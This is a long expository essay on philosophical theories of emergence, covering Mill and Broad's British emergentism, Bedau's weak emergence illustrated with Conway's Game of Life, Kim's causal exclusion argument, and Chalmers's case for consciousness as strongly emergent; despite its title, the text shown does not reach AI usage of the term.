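# Weak and strong emergence in philosophy, and what AI researchers mean by "emergent"

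## The British emergentists, from Mill to Broad (1843 to the 1920s)

Philosophers call a property of a whole emergent when it depends on the parts but is also something over and above them. Proposed examples include the chemical behaviour of compounds, life and conscious experience. The idea falls between reductionism, which holds that a whole is nothing more than its parts suitably arranged, and dualism, which holds that minds or living things contain some ingredient besides matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as dependence joined with autonomy. It is hard to see how one property could have both, because if the parts and their arrangement settle everything about the whole, there seems to be nothing left for the whole to add.

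The micro level of a system is its parts and the rules they follow, and the macro level is the whole system and its properties. The same object can be at either level. A molecule, for example, is the whole when we start from its electrons and a part when we study cells. The macro level supervenes on the micro level when there can be no macro difference without a micro difference. Two glasses of water that match molecule for molecule in position and motion must therefore have the same temperature. A macro property is deducible in principle if someone with unlimited knowledge of the micro level and unlimited computing power could derive it, as anyone can derive a wall's weight from the weights of its bricks.

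In this vocabulary, emergentists hold that some properties supervene on the micro level but cannot be deduced from it. Jaegwon Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, attributes this combination to the British writers of the 1920s. Part of the vocabulary came later, though, and when those writers used "supervene" they could simply mean "follow upon".

### Mill's two modes of causation

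The British discussion starts with John Stuart Mill's "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill wanted to know when we can predict the joint effect of several causes from what each does alone. In mechanics we usually can, because the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, a principle Mill called the composition of causes. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. The principle holds even when the causes cancel. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but each has had its full effect.

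Chemical combination does not follow the mechanical pattern. Mill wrote that "not a trace of the properties of hydrogen or of oxygen is observable" in water, and that the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Living bodies depart from the pattern even further. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but we could not learn from studying them that a tongue can taste. In such cases new laws, which Mill called "heteropathic", replace some of the old ones but never all of them. A compound still weighs what its elements weigh, and the materials of a plant still obey mechanical and chemical laws after acquiring vital properties.

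Mill thought chemistry could become a deductive science if chemists found enough fixed principles connecting the properties of a compound with those of its elements. He thought such principles might exist, still undiscovered, and counted Dalton's law of definite proportions as one for quantities. A joint effect can fail to be a sum and still follow from the parts by a more complicated rule. Mill's chemical mode is therefore a much wider category than non-deducibility, though he did hold that the laws of life would never follow from the laws of the ingredients alone.

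According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in 1875 and contrasted emergent effects with "resultant" ones, which we can calculate by adding and subtracting causes.

The word became popular only in the 1920s. Samuel Alexander, in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), held that new qualities such as life cannot be explained and that investigators should accept them with "natural piety". The biologist C. Lloyd Morgan, in *Emergent Evolution* (1923), described a history of the world in which matter, life and mind appear in turn, each genuinely new. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026), in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*, argue that this concern with novelty over time sets Morgan apart from present-day accounts. Those accounts mostly follow C. D. Broad, who asked how a whole relates to its parts at a single moment.

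### Broad's definition

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) approached emergence through a dispute in biology. Vitalists such as Hans Driesch explained the behaviour of living things by a special component, an "entelechy", which dead matter lacks. Mechanists held that the behaviour follows from the ordinary chemical parts and their arrangement. Broad thought many people had accepted entelechies only because they found mechanism unbelievable and saw no other option. He proposed that living things have no extra component, but that their behaviour still cannot be deduced from their parts and arrangement.

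Broad's definition has three clauses about a whole made up of constituents A, B and C in a relation R, which he writes R(A, B, C). The first is that every whole with constituents of those kinds in that kind of relation has the same characteristic properties. This is the dependence half of the puzzle, and Broad meant it strictly, calling the properties of silver chloride "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine. The second is that A, B and C can also occur in other combinations, where we can study them. The third, the only one a mechanist rejects, is that the characteristic properties of the whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C, whether "in isolation or in other wholes" of a different form.

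The definition fails without the words about other wholes. Broad showed why with the example of two taps running into a tank. We may know how much water each delivers per minute by itself, but it does not follow logically that both together will deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly, and if one is hot and the other cold, the volume may change on mixing. Even the rule for combining two forces came from experiment, not from the law of either force. So every whole would count as emergent if the deducer could use only knowledge of the parts in isolation, and none would if the deducer could also examine samples of the whole in question.

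Broad drew a line between the clock and silver chloride. A person who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave, because the rules for springs, wheels and pendulums can be learned from other systems. But so far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could not predict the properties of silver chloride from other compounds of silver or chlorine, and had to study silver chloride itself. Broad called the law connecting its properties with those of its elements "an unique and ultimate law", meaning that it was neither a special case of a more general law nor a combination of several laws.

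Max Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, objects that if the parts fix the properties of the whole, then there is a law by which they do so, and once we know that law we can derive an emergent property like any other. The distinction between emergent and ordinary properties then disappears. Broad could grant the derivation, because by an emergent law he meant one that we can learn only from samples of the whole. The disagreement is about which laws belong to the micro level. Kim allows the deducer all the laws that operate among the parts, and replaces Broad's "most complete knowledge" with a complete set of truths, so that emergence doesn't depend on what anyone happens to know. Silver chloride is then emergent if and only if its special law is not among those truths.

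Broad called the additional laws "trans-ordinal". He pictured the world as a series of orders, in which, for example, chemical compounds make up living bodies. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within one order, while a trans-ordinal law connects adjacent orders. Under a trans-ordinal law, it is an irreducible fact that anything with certain constituents in a certain arrangement has a certain new property. If the power of reproduction is emergent, the law that all bodies with a certain chemical make-up can reproduce is trans-ordinal. Other properties of a living body need not be emergent. Broad expected much of what the heart does to follow from ordinary chemistry and mechanics, and a body's mass is not a new property.

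Broad saw nothing unscientific in trans-ordinal laws. Once discovered, they serve for prediction and control as well as any other law. They are peculiar only in that we can't discover them until we have an actual instance of the higher order. The drawback is a less unified picture of nature, with a hierarchy of sciences instead of a single one.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

The phrase "cannot be deduced, even in theory" needs explaining, because many deductions are possible in theory but too hard in practice. To remove that difficulty, Broad replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation easily and perceives the structure of atoms as readily as we perceive haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel, like us, cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without samples.

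If chemistry is instead entirely mechanistic, the archangel could deduce everything in a textbook entry on ammonia except its pungent smell. He could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the compound has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could also work out what the molecules would do to the mucous membrane and the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that a smell would accompany those changes, still less that particular smell, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself."

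Broad regarded whether chemical behaviour is emergent as an open question for scientists. Chemistry offered "the most plausible example" of emergent behaviour, but he conceded that an apparently emergent law of chemistry or physiology might always reflect our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weakness at mathematics. He made no such concession for smells, colours and other felt qualities. He held that the laws tying them to microscopic events, which he called "trans-physical", are necessarily emergent. We can describe a motion nobody has ever witnessed by giving its direction and velocity, he argued, but nobody could form the concept of sky-blue from the general concept of colour without having seen that shade.

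Kim points out that a deduction can fail because the deducer lacks the concept of the property, or because the deducer has the concept but still cannot make the derivation. Broad's remark about sky-blue establishes at most the first kind of failure. If an archangel with no sense of smell cannot predict the smell of ammonia, that may be due more to the archangel's limits than to anything about ammonia. The harder case is an archangel who remembers every smell and has to work out which one belongs to ammonia. Broad was sure this archangel would fail too, but the point about concepts does not show it. This left the argument unfinished, and later defenders of emergence would rely most on consciousness as their candidate for an emergent property.

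### Quantum mechanics and the decline of the movement

In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bind into a molecule. Developments like this are central to Brian McLaughlin's "The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism" (1992), which became the standard history. On McLaughlin's reading, the emergentists believed in "configurational forces", which act only when particles come together in certain arrangements and which add to the fundamental forces of physics. The idea was coherent and could have been true, and while nobody could explain chemical bonding, chemistry looked like good evidence for it. Then physicists began to explain bonding with the same laws that govern electrons and nuclei elsewhere, and the emergentists lost their best evidence. McLaughlin concluded that "advances in science, not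 philosophical criticism" brought the movement down.

Broad's text supports part of this. He repeatedly qualifies his claims about silver chloride with "so far as we know", and he said that what was missing was a general law from which the behaviour of any compound would follow. Quantum mechanics is at least a serious candidate for that law. It does not affect his argument about the smell of ammonia, because that argument already grants the archangel a perfect mechanistic chemistry.

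McLaughlin's account is now disputed as history. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, searched the literature of the period and found no text that treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several writers thought it helped emergentism. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that biology has to start from life as "an elementary fact" that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical objections. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergentism must either tie the higher level so closely to the lower that it collapses into materialism, or loosen the tie and become dualism. The logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science and distrusted metaphysics, rejected the appeal to natural piety.

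Some of this criticism does not apply to Broad. Hilbert and Sartenaer endorse the complaint that he had no reason to treat the laws of motion as knowable in advance and those of chemistry as knowable only by experience, but Broad said plainly that both rest on experiment. He was contrasting a rule that carries over to wholes of every kind with a rule that covers a single compound. Hilbert and Sartenaer address only why philosophers lost interest in emergence, not whether chemistry still supports it, and they expressly leave McLaughlin's verdict that the doctrine is false uncontested.

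Some philosophers of chemistry do contest the second. In *Is There Downward Causation in Chemistry?* (2006), Robin Hendry argues that the reduction is less complete than the standard history suggests. In quantum mechanics, a molecule's behaviour follows from its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for the energy of its nuclei and electrons. As *Is chemistry supervenient on physics?* (2015) summarizes his argument, chemists do not derive a molecule's shape from the fundamental Hamiltonian. They assume a geometry, which is itself chemical information, treat the nuclei as slow-moving, and calculate from there.

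Eric Scerri, though a critic of Hendry, sets out the underlying difficulty in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*. Compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements have identical Hamiltonians, so this fundamental description does not by itself distinguish them. Broad happened to use such a pair, acetone and propionaldehyde, which behave very differently although both contain three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom.

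Whether this rescues emergence in chemistry depends on what the archangel has to deduce. Broad's definition concerns the properties of R(A, B, C), and the deducer may know the relation R. If the archangel only has to deduce acetone's behaviour from its structure, it can take the structure as given, and Hendry's point does little to weaken the mechanist's position. But Broad also expected the archangel of a mechanistic chemistry to work out which compounds would form and what structure ammonia "must" have. Hendry finds that derivation missing, which falls short of the impossibility that Broad's definition requires.

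## Bedau's weak emergence: derivable, but only by simulation (1997 to the 2010s)

Broad called a property emergent if nobody, however good at calculation, could deduce it from the parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau dropped that requirement and called a property emergent if it follows from the micro level but we can derive it only by working through what the parts do, step by step. He wanted to capture how researchers in fields such as chaos theory and artificial life already used the word. They called patterns in their computer models emergent without supposing that anything in those patterns was independent of the rules they had programmed.

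### The definition

Bedau's definition applies to a system S made of micro-level parts, which may come and go, as molecules do in a living body. The microstates of S are the states of its individual parts, and a macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of an arrangement of microstates. The microdynamic D is the rule by which the microstates change over time. It is usually local, so what a part does next depends only on the parts near it. A macrostate P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the external conditions of S, but only by simulation.

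The external conditions are whatever acts on the microstates from outside the system. A closed system with a deterministic rule has only one, its initial state. In an open system, they include every part that enters or leaves. If the rule involves chance, Bedau also counts each chance outcome as an external condition. Someone trying to derive the macrostate is therefore given all the chance outcomes in advance and has to derive it from them and the rule.

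To derive P by simulation, we apply D to the initial microstates and then to each result in turn, checking at each stage whether P has appeared. This always works, because P consists of nothing but microstates. Often there is a quicker way. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives the example of a bacterium whose descendants all divide in two every generation. We could find the population after n generations by adding the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, or 1,048,575 for 20 generations. We could also double the total n times, or use the formula 2ⁿ without working out the generations in between. A formula also gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any future moment. Nobody has one for the ball in a pinball machine, so we have to follow the ball from one collision to the next.

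A property that can be derived by a shortcut, like the bacterial formula, is not weakly emergent. Bedau links weak emergence to computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A system is computationally irreducible if no computation essentially simpler than the system's own process can derive its behaviour.

### Between nominal and strong emergence

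Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) places weak emergence between two other notions. Nominal emergence is the broadest, and requires only that a whole have a kind of property that its parts cannot have. For example, a cup of water is transparent, but a single molecule is neither transparent nor opaque. A circle has a shape, while its points have none. But if we know that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre, we can tell at once that they form a circle, so its shape is what Lewes called a resultant property. Bedau thought a useful notion of emergence should exclude such cases.

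Strong emergence is nominal emergence plus causal powers that do not reduce to those of the parts. Weak emergence adds only the requirement that deriving the whole's behavior from its parts takes a simulation. Nothing can be both weakly and strongly emergent, because the causal powers of a weakly emergent thing come entirely from its parts.

Broad would have classified weakly emergent properties as mechanistic, because his archangel can do any calculation and so could derive them, however long the derivation. If Broad was right about silver chloride, its properties don't meet Bedau's definition, because no simulation from the laws of silver and chlorine would produce them.

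### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the four diagonal ones, and all the cells change together in discrete steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. This birth-death rule is the whole microdynamic, and the starting pattern is the only external condition.

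Some patterns are easy to work out by hand. In a two-by-two block, each cell has three living neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. A "blinker" is a row of three living cells that alternates between a row and a column. A "glider" is a five-cell pattern that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Once a pattern repeats, we can predict all its later states.

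The R pentomino also has five living cells. In a three-by-three square, they occupy the centre and right of the top row, the left and centre of the middle row, and the centre of the bottom row. At the first step the central cell dies, because it has four living neighbours. The other four survive and the two empty corners on the left come alive, which makes six. We can work out the next step in the same way, but no simple sequence appears. OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in an online catalogue of number sequences, gives the first counts as 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11 and 18.

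Bedau asks whether the R pentomino grows forever. Some patterns do, because they keep producing gliders that fly away. As far as anyone knows, we can answer the question only by running the pattern, and when we do, the growth stops after 1,103 steps. By comparison, every other shape made of fewer than six cells joined at their edges settles within ten steps, according to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*.

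Bedau says the final pattern fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. That region cannot contain the whole pattern, because the 116 living cells that LifeWiki counts at the end include six gliders, which keep moving outward. His example still holds, because by growth he meant an increase in the number of living cells, and that number stays at 116.

For contrast, Bedau puts two other rules on the same grid. Under "All Life", every cell is alive at the next step, whatever its state and its neighbours' states, so the grid is full after one step and stays full. Under "Spreading Life", a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour was alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a square that extends by one cell in every direction at each step, so after t steps it has (2t + 1)² living cells. We can calculate that it has 4,870,849 after 1,103 steps without drawing any of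 the earlier squares.

Neither of these rules produces weak emergence, even though no single cell could be a large square of living cells. In all three systems, a local rule determines what every cell does, and the large patterns consist only of cells. The only difference is that many patterns in the Game of Life seem impossible to derive without simulation.

### Predictable in principle

Since a simulation yields every macrostate, weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle. Bedau acknowledges that this departs from Broad, but he thinks he keeps some of the spirit of the older view, because the only way to find out what the R pentomino will do is to follow it step by step, and some philosophers would not call that a prediction. But a fast computer can finish the 1,103 steps long before a slow one does, so its result can be a prediction in the ordinary sense.

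Even a reasoner far more capable than a human would need to simulate. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that makes no mistakes and works far faster than we do. The name refers to the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who described an intellect able to compute the whole future from the present. The supercalculator's derivation for the R pentomino might look instantaneous to us, but it too would have gone through every step.

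Weak emergence also doesn't depend on what anyone has discovered. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino tomorrow, we would learn that its halt had never been weakly emergent. Bedau's claim is about which derivations exist, and a derivation, like a proof, can exist before anyone finds it. The philosopher Alan Baker draws a comparison with irrational numbers. We define them as numbers that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but whether a number is irrational doesn't depend on anyone's skill at arithmetic.

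For the same reason, surprise is irrelevant. Someone who has watched the R pentomino a hundred times expects it to stop, but its stopping is still weakly emergent. Bedau makes a similar point with a variant he calls "3-3 Life", in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few stable or blinking remnants. After seeing this happen several times, we can confidently predict that the next pattern will not grow forever. Bedau still counts the absence of growth as weakly emergent, because we learned about it by observation, much as we learn that rocks break windows, and a derivation in his sense has to start from the micro facts and give certainty.

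Bedau thought that much of the science of complex systems consists of finding such regularities by experiment. His 1997 paper describes one in Norman Packard's computer model of evolution. Simulated creatures search for food and pass on their search strategies, with mutations. In one version, each creature also inherited a mutation rate, which could itself mutate. Natural selection brought the rates down to between roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, between the rates at which a population's genes hardly change and those at which they never settle. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose while the population relearned how to find food, and then fell back. Nobody had programmed this adjustment, and Bedau saw no way to derive it except by running the model.

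### How we could know that there is no short cut

Bedau conceded that we generally have no proof that a system lacks a short cut. He knew of no such proof for the R pentomino, and allowed that there might not be one. He relied instead on what people have learned from running these systems. So although weak emergence does not depend on what we know, any particular claim of weak emergence is provisional, and finding a formula that provides a short cut could overturn it.

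He does cite a theorem about the Game of Life in general. Conway showed that suitable patterns can carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem then implies that no single algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that this implies little about particular cases. There may still be many separate methods, each working for a large class of patterns. We already have easy methods for blocks and blinkers, and the theorem does not exclude another that covers the R pentomino.

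Tabatabaei Ghomi's larger objection is that irreducibility rules out prediction only if predictions must meet impossibly high standards, such as perfect precision or success in every case. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2006) grouped neighbouring cells of some irreducible systems into larger cells, and found that the resulting coarser patterns followed much simpler rules, which did have short cuts. Scientists are usually content with such coarse predictions. If we insist on perfect ones, every natural system counts as emergent, because nobody predicts any real system perfectly.

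This weakens Bedau's claims about nature more than his claims about the Game of Life. Whether the R pentomino grows forever is a yes-or-no question in a system whose rules we know exactly. A real pendulum has friction and air resistance, so the formula for an ideal one is only approximately true of it. We have to choose a model of the pendulum before we can say whether its swing is weakly emergent, and the answer may depend on the model.

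### Simulation, degrees and randomness

Baker doubts that we can draw a clear line between simulation and other reasoning. The R pentomino is a difficult case. Running it gives us the pattern at step 1,103, but no finite run can show that the population will never rise again. To show that, we have to argue that blocks stay as they are, that blinkers repeat, and that the departing gliders have nothing left to hit. A defender of Bedau can answer that the derivation still has to include the first 1,103 steps, and that "only by simulation" need not mean "by simulation and nothing else". That seems right, but it raises the question of how much simulation a derivation must contain.

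Paul Hovda (2008) made emergence a matter of degree, which removes the need for a cut-off. As Tabatabaei Ghomi describes the proposal, a fact is more emergent the more computation we need to derive it. The permanence of a block would score very low, because deriving it takes one application of the rule, and the halt of the R pentomino would score much higher. Bedau had already accepted a spectrum, and in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) he calls Hovda's measure the most precise he knows. Hovda admits that the amount of computation may depend on the formal system used for the derivation. Two people could therefore give the same pattern different scores without either making a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with Bedau's view that weak emergence is independent of us.

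A different objection is that Bedau's definition includes pure disorder. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, notes that a random scatter of living and dead cells may also be derivable only by simulation, though it has no pattern to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's state. A regular array of blocks meets this requirement, unlike a completely random scatter.

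The extra condition excludes less than it seems to. To make compressibility objective, Berenstain appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. But any state that develops from a small starting pattern can be produced by a short program consisting of the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. Under a rule Bedau calls "2-2 Life", most patterns grow into a chaotic mass that spreads without end. Once such a mass covers thousands of cells, the program is far shorter than a list of those cells, so the mass counts as compressible however disorderly it looks. The condition excludes only disorder that was already present in a large random starting pattern.

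Berenstain also defends Bedau against Jessica Wilson, who argues that Bedau's weak emergence concerns only our knowledge, because the macrostates still reduce to microstates. Berenstain replies that some limits on derivation come from the subject matter and not from whoever is doing the deriving, like the limit that Gödel's incompleteness theorem identifies in arithmetic. This is a good reason to call weak emergence objective, but it does not show that anything exists over and above the parts, which Bedau never claimed.

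### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, objects to the noun "emergence". On the common definition, high-level behaviour is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. He says that this definition, taken literally, fits everything above the level of quarks, so the word excludes nothing. He also argues that the word explains nothing, because people who learn that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions about minds.

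The first charge does not hold against Bedau's definition, and Spreading Life shows this better than All Life. Under All Life, a cell's neighbours make no difference, so there is no real interaction. The large patterns in Spreading Life arise from interactions between cells, yet none of them is weakly emergent. How much the definition excludes outside such simple grids is less clear. Bedau calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception", and allows that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. He does not regard this as a flaw, because he leaves it to scientists to choose the cases worth studying.

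The contrast with All Life helps much less against the second charge. The birth-death rule and the starting pattern together explain why the R pentomino stops growing. Someone who knew only that the pattern's fate was weakly emergent could not say whether it stopped growing at step 1,103, at step 10 or never. The label still carries some information because it implies that looking for a formula is a waste of time, and finding one would prove the label wrong.

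Yudkowsky does not object to saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a specific, detailed model follows. Bedau's definition also requires such a model, because we cannot simulate a system until we have specified its parts and the rule they follow. "Intelligence is emergent", with no parts or rule given, fails both Yudkowsky's standard and Bedau's.

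## Downward causation and Chalmers's strong emergence (1990 to 2006)

In Bedau's weak emergence, the whole has no causal influence beyond that of its parts. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, in "Emergent Properties" (1994), defined a kind of emergence in which it does. An emergent property in O'Connor's sense supervenes on the properties of the parts, but none of the parts has it. It is not structural, meaning that it does not consist merely of the parts' having certain properties and relations, and it directly influences how the parts behave. Being a glider does not qualify, because a glider is just living cells in a certain arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups O'Connor's view with others that say wholes have fundamentally new powers, which could not be produced by adding up the powers of the parts.

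Downward causation occurs when a macro-level cause produces a micro-level effect. Kim (1999) argued in *Making Sense of Emergence* that emergent properties can have no effects without downward causation. His reason is that we can bring about a property that depends on a base only by bringing about the base. For example, a sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it a suitable shape and texture. Similarly, if a pain causes a feeling of dread, and the dread depends on a brain state, then the pain has to cause that brain state.

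Kim thought some downward causation was ordinary. For example, a falling one-kilogram vase scatters air molecules, though no part of the vase has a mass of one kilogram. He objected to the idea that a whole could act on its own parts at the same moment that it depends on them. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had compared the mind's influence on nerve impulses to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its own molecules along. If the wheel's motion at noon depends on what a molecule is doing at noon, that motion cannot also cause what the molecule is doing then. But it can affect where the molecule is a second later without circularity. Emergentists need only this delayed kind of effect, but Kim's main argument is that emergent properties cannot have delayed effects either.

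### The exclusion argument

Let M be an emergent property such as a pain, and let P be the brain state on which it depends. M seems to cause a later physical event E, such as the firing of the neurons that pull a hand away. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the argument has premises along these lines:

1. M supervenes on the micro level, so M must occur whenever P does.
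2. M and P are distinct properties.
3. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical.
4. Effects do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.

Given closure, E has a sufficient physical cause, most plausibly P. If M also causes E, then E has two sufficient causes, as when two rocks hit a target at the same instant. That can happen by coincidence, but not plausibly every time a pain moves a hand, so M does not cause E. The same reasoning applies to any other physical event, so M has no physical effects. It has no mental effects either, because it could produce them only through the brain.

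We can restore the pain's effects by identifying it with the brain state, but then the pain is no longer emergent. Otherwise we have to accept epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have no effects. Kim's *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (2006) concludes that emergentism "cannot live without downward causation but it cannot live with it either."

The argument also applies to many philosophers who reject emergentism. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties belong to physical things but are not identical to physical properties. Crane (2001) argues in *The significance of emergence* that they are emergentists in all but name, and that mental causation is a problem for both groups for the same reason.

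### Denying closure

Strong emergentists usually reject closure. They hold that the laws governing particles in simpler surroundings do not fully determine what the neurons will do, and that M determines the rest. This does not contradict the equations of physics. McLaughlin, the historian of the British movement, observed that the basic equations of motion take whatever forces or energies are present as inputs, so a new force would be one more input. But nobody has found such a force. If brains contained one, we might expect to detect an interaction that the known forces cannot explain, as physicists did with the weak nuclear force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLaughlin saw "not a scintilla of evidence" for any such forces.

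Denying closure is also not enough to answer Kim's 1999 version, which does not mention closure. Kim argues that P is sufficient for M and M is sufficient for E, so P is sufficient for E, and we can explain E without M. An emergentist can reply that P is sufficient for E only because it brings M with it. Similarly, pressing a switch is sufficient to light a room only because a current then flows, and the current still helps cause the light. Kim answers that the switch causes the current, whereas P does not cause M, because the brain state (P) and the pain (M) occur together and emergence is not a causal relation.

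O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong (2005) rejected that last step. In their account, suitably arranged parts cause the emergent property, which comes slightly later, so P, M and E can form an ordinary causal chain. This seems to remove Kim's obstacle. But if the causation involves chance, the same arrangement of parts might produce the property on one occasion and not on another, and then the property no longer supervenes on the parts.

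### The glider gun

Bedau accepts causal closure but denies that the macro and micro causes are separate. He argues that a weakly emergent cause is just many micro causes combined over time, so the micro causes don't exclude it. For example, when an ocean wave knocks down a sandcastle, it dislodges individual grains of sand, but nobody thinks the wave is a cause in addition to its water molecules or that it violates the laws governing them.

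His worked example is a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps producing gliders. The one he describes sends out a glider every 46 steps, always along the same diagonal. Bedau picks a cell in their path and calls it "cell 17". It comes alive when a glider reaches it, stays alive for four steps, and by his count is then dead for 42 steps until the next glider arrives. (The count is off by one. Every cell that a glider crosses comes alive again for a single step as the glider leaves, so cell 17 is dead for 41 steps in every 46.)

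The gun causes this rhythm, although cell 17 responds only to its eight neighbours. The gun affects cell 17 only through the birth-death rule, which every cell along the way follows. This causation is not circular, because the effect comes later than the cause.

Bedau argues that the gun is more than a convenient name for what the cells do. He contrasts it with a disorderly pattern that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, which the histories of the individual cells fully explain. For a gun, those histories leave out that six more gliders would follow if something destroyed the first six, and that many differently built guns would have produced the same stream. He makes the same point about a transit strike that fills the roads and makes everyone late for work. Tracing what held up each car would not tell us that people would have been late even if different cars had been on the road.

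Kim could accept nearly all of this, because he allows higher-level properties to be causes if they reduce to lower-level ones. The glider gun therefore doesn't support O'Connor's view, which defines emergent properties as more than an arrangement of parts.

Bedau considered strong emergence coherent but "scientifically irrelevant". He said that nearly every attempt to give evidence for it went back to one example, Sperry's explanation of consciousness from the 1960s. He added that irreducible powers could play at best a primitive role in science, because nothing could explain them. The lack of evidence is the more serious objection, because fundamental forces have no deeper explanation either, and physicists still added electromagnetism to the known laws once they had evidence for it. Bedau also conceded that no one had yet explained consciousness in terms of the micro level, and that it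 might turn out to be strongly emergent.

### Chalmers's two definitions

David Chalmers, the best-known defender of that possibility, defined strong emergence by what we can deduce, as Broad had done, and left out causal powers. In *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent with respect to a low-level domain when truths about the phenomenon are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in that domain, and weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the domain. Both definitions already appear in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), his draft for a workshop in Granada, where he describes them as first approximations.

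Gliders in the Game of Life are weakly but not strongly emergent. Someone who knows only the game's rule may well not expect them, but anyone can deduce them from the rule and a starting pattern with enough calculation. Chalmers thinks that strongly emergent phenomena will usually be weakly emergent too, because a phenomenon that nobody could deduce is likely to be unexpected. He recommends Bedau's 1997 paper on weak emergence, but he doesn't mention simulation in his own definition.

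Chalmers argues that weak emergence supports physicalism, because it shows how much unexpected variety can come from simple laws. Strong emergence would count against it, because there would have to be fundamental laws beyond those of physics.

### The argument from consciousness

Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be that system. He uses two thought experiments to argue that no amount of physical information would let us deduce the facts about experience.

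One thought experiment concerns a colour-blind scientist who knows every physical fact about brains. She can work out how light from a tomato affects the eye and visual cortex, and what people will say when they see the tomato. It seems she still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Kim's objection to Broad's archangel also applies to her, since she may fail only because she lacks the concept of the experience.

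The other thought experiment avoids this objection. Chalmers describes a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences, or in which people have different ones, and he sees no contradiction in the description. If there is none, nobody can deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, because a valid deduction would make it contradictory to accept the physical facts and deny the experience. This holds even for someone who has seen red and has all the relevant concepts. The argument depends on whether the description is free of contradictions, including any too well hidden for us to notice.

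Chalmers finds it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would always duplicate the experience, so he does not conclude that experience is independent of the brain. But if logic does not guarantee that the experience is duplicated, a law of nature has to, and that law does not follow from physics. He calls such laws "fundamental psychophysical laws" and compares them with Broad's trans-ordinal laws, which connect one level of nature with the next.

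Chalmers doubts that anything besides consciousness is strongly emergent. He argues that an unlimited reasoner could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, reply that this depends on what counts as a fact about consciousness. Nobody could deduce the price of a coffee without knowing what people believe and want, so the facts about consciousness would have to include those facts. They add that if we cannot derive what ought to be from what is, any moral truths would be strongly emergent too.

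### A physicalist reply

A physicalist can reply that the world without experience is contradictory. Kim's account of reduction shows how this reply would work, using genes as the model. A gene is by definition whatever passes on traits from parents to offspring, and biologists found that DNA does this. So it is impossible for a world to have DNA that does everything it does here and yet have no genes, even if someone who knew no biology could seem to imagine such a world.

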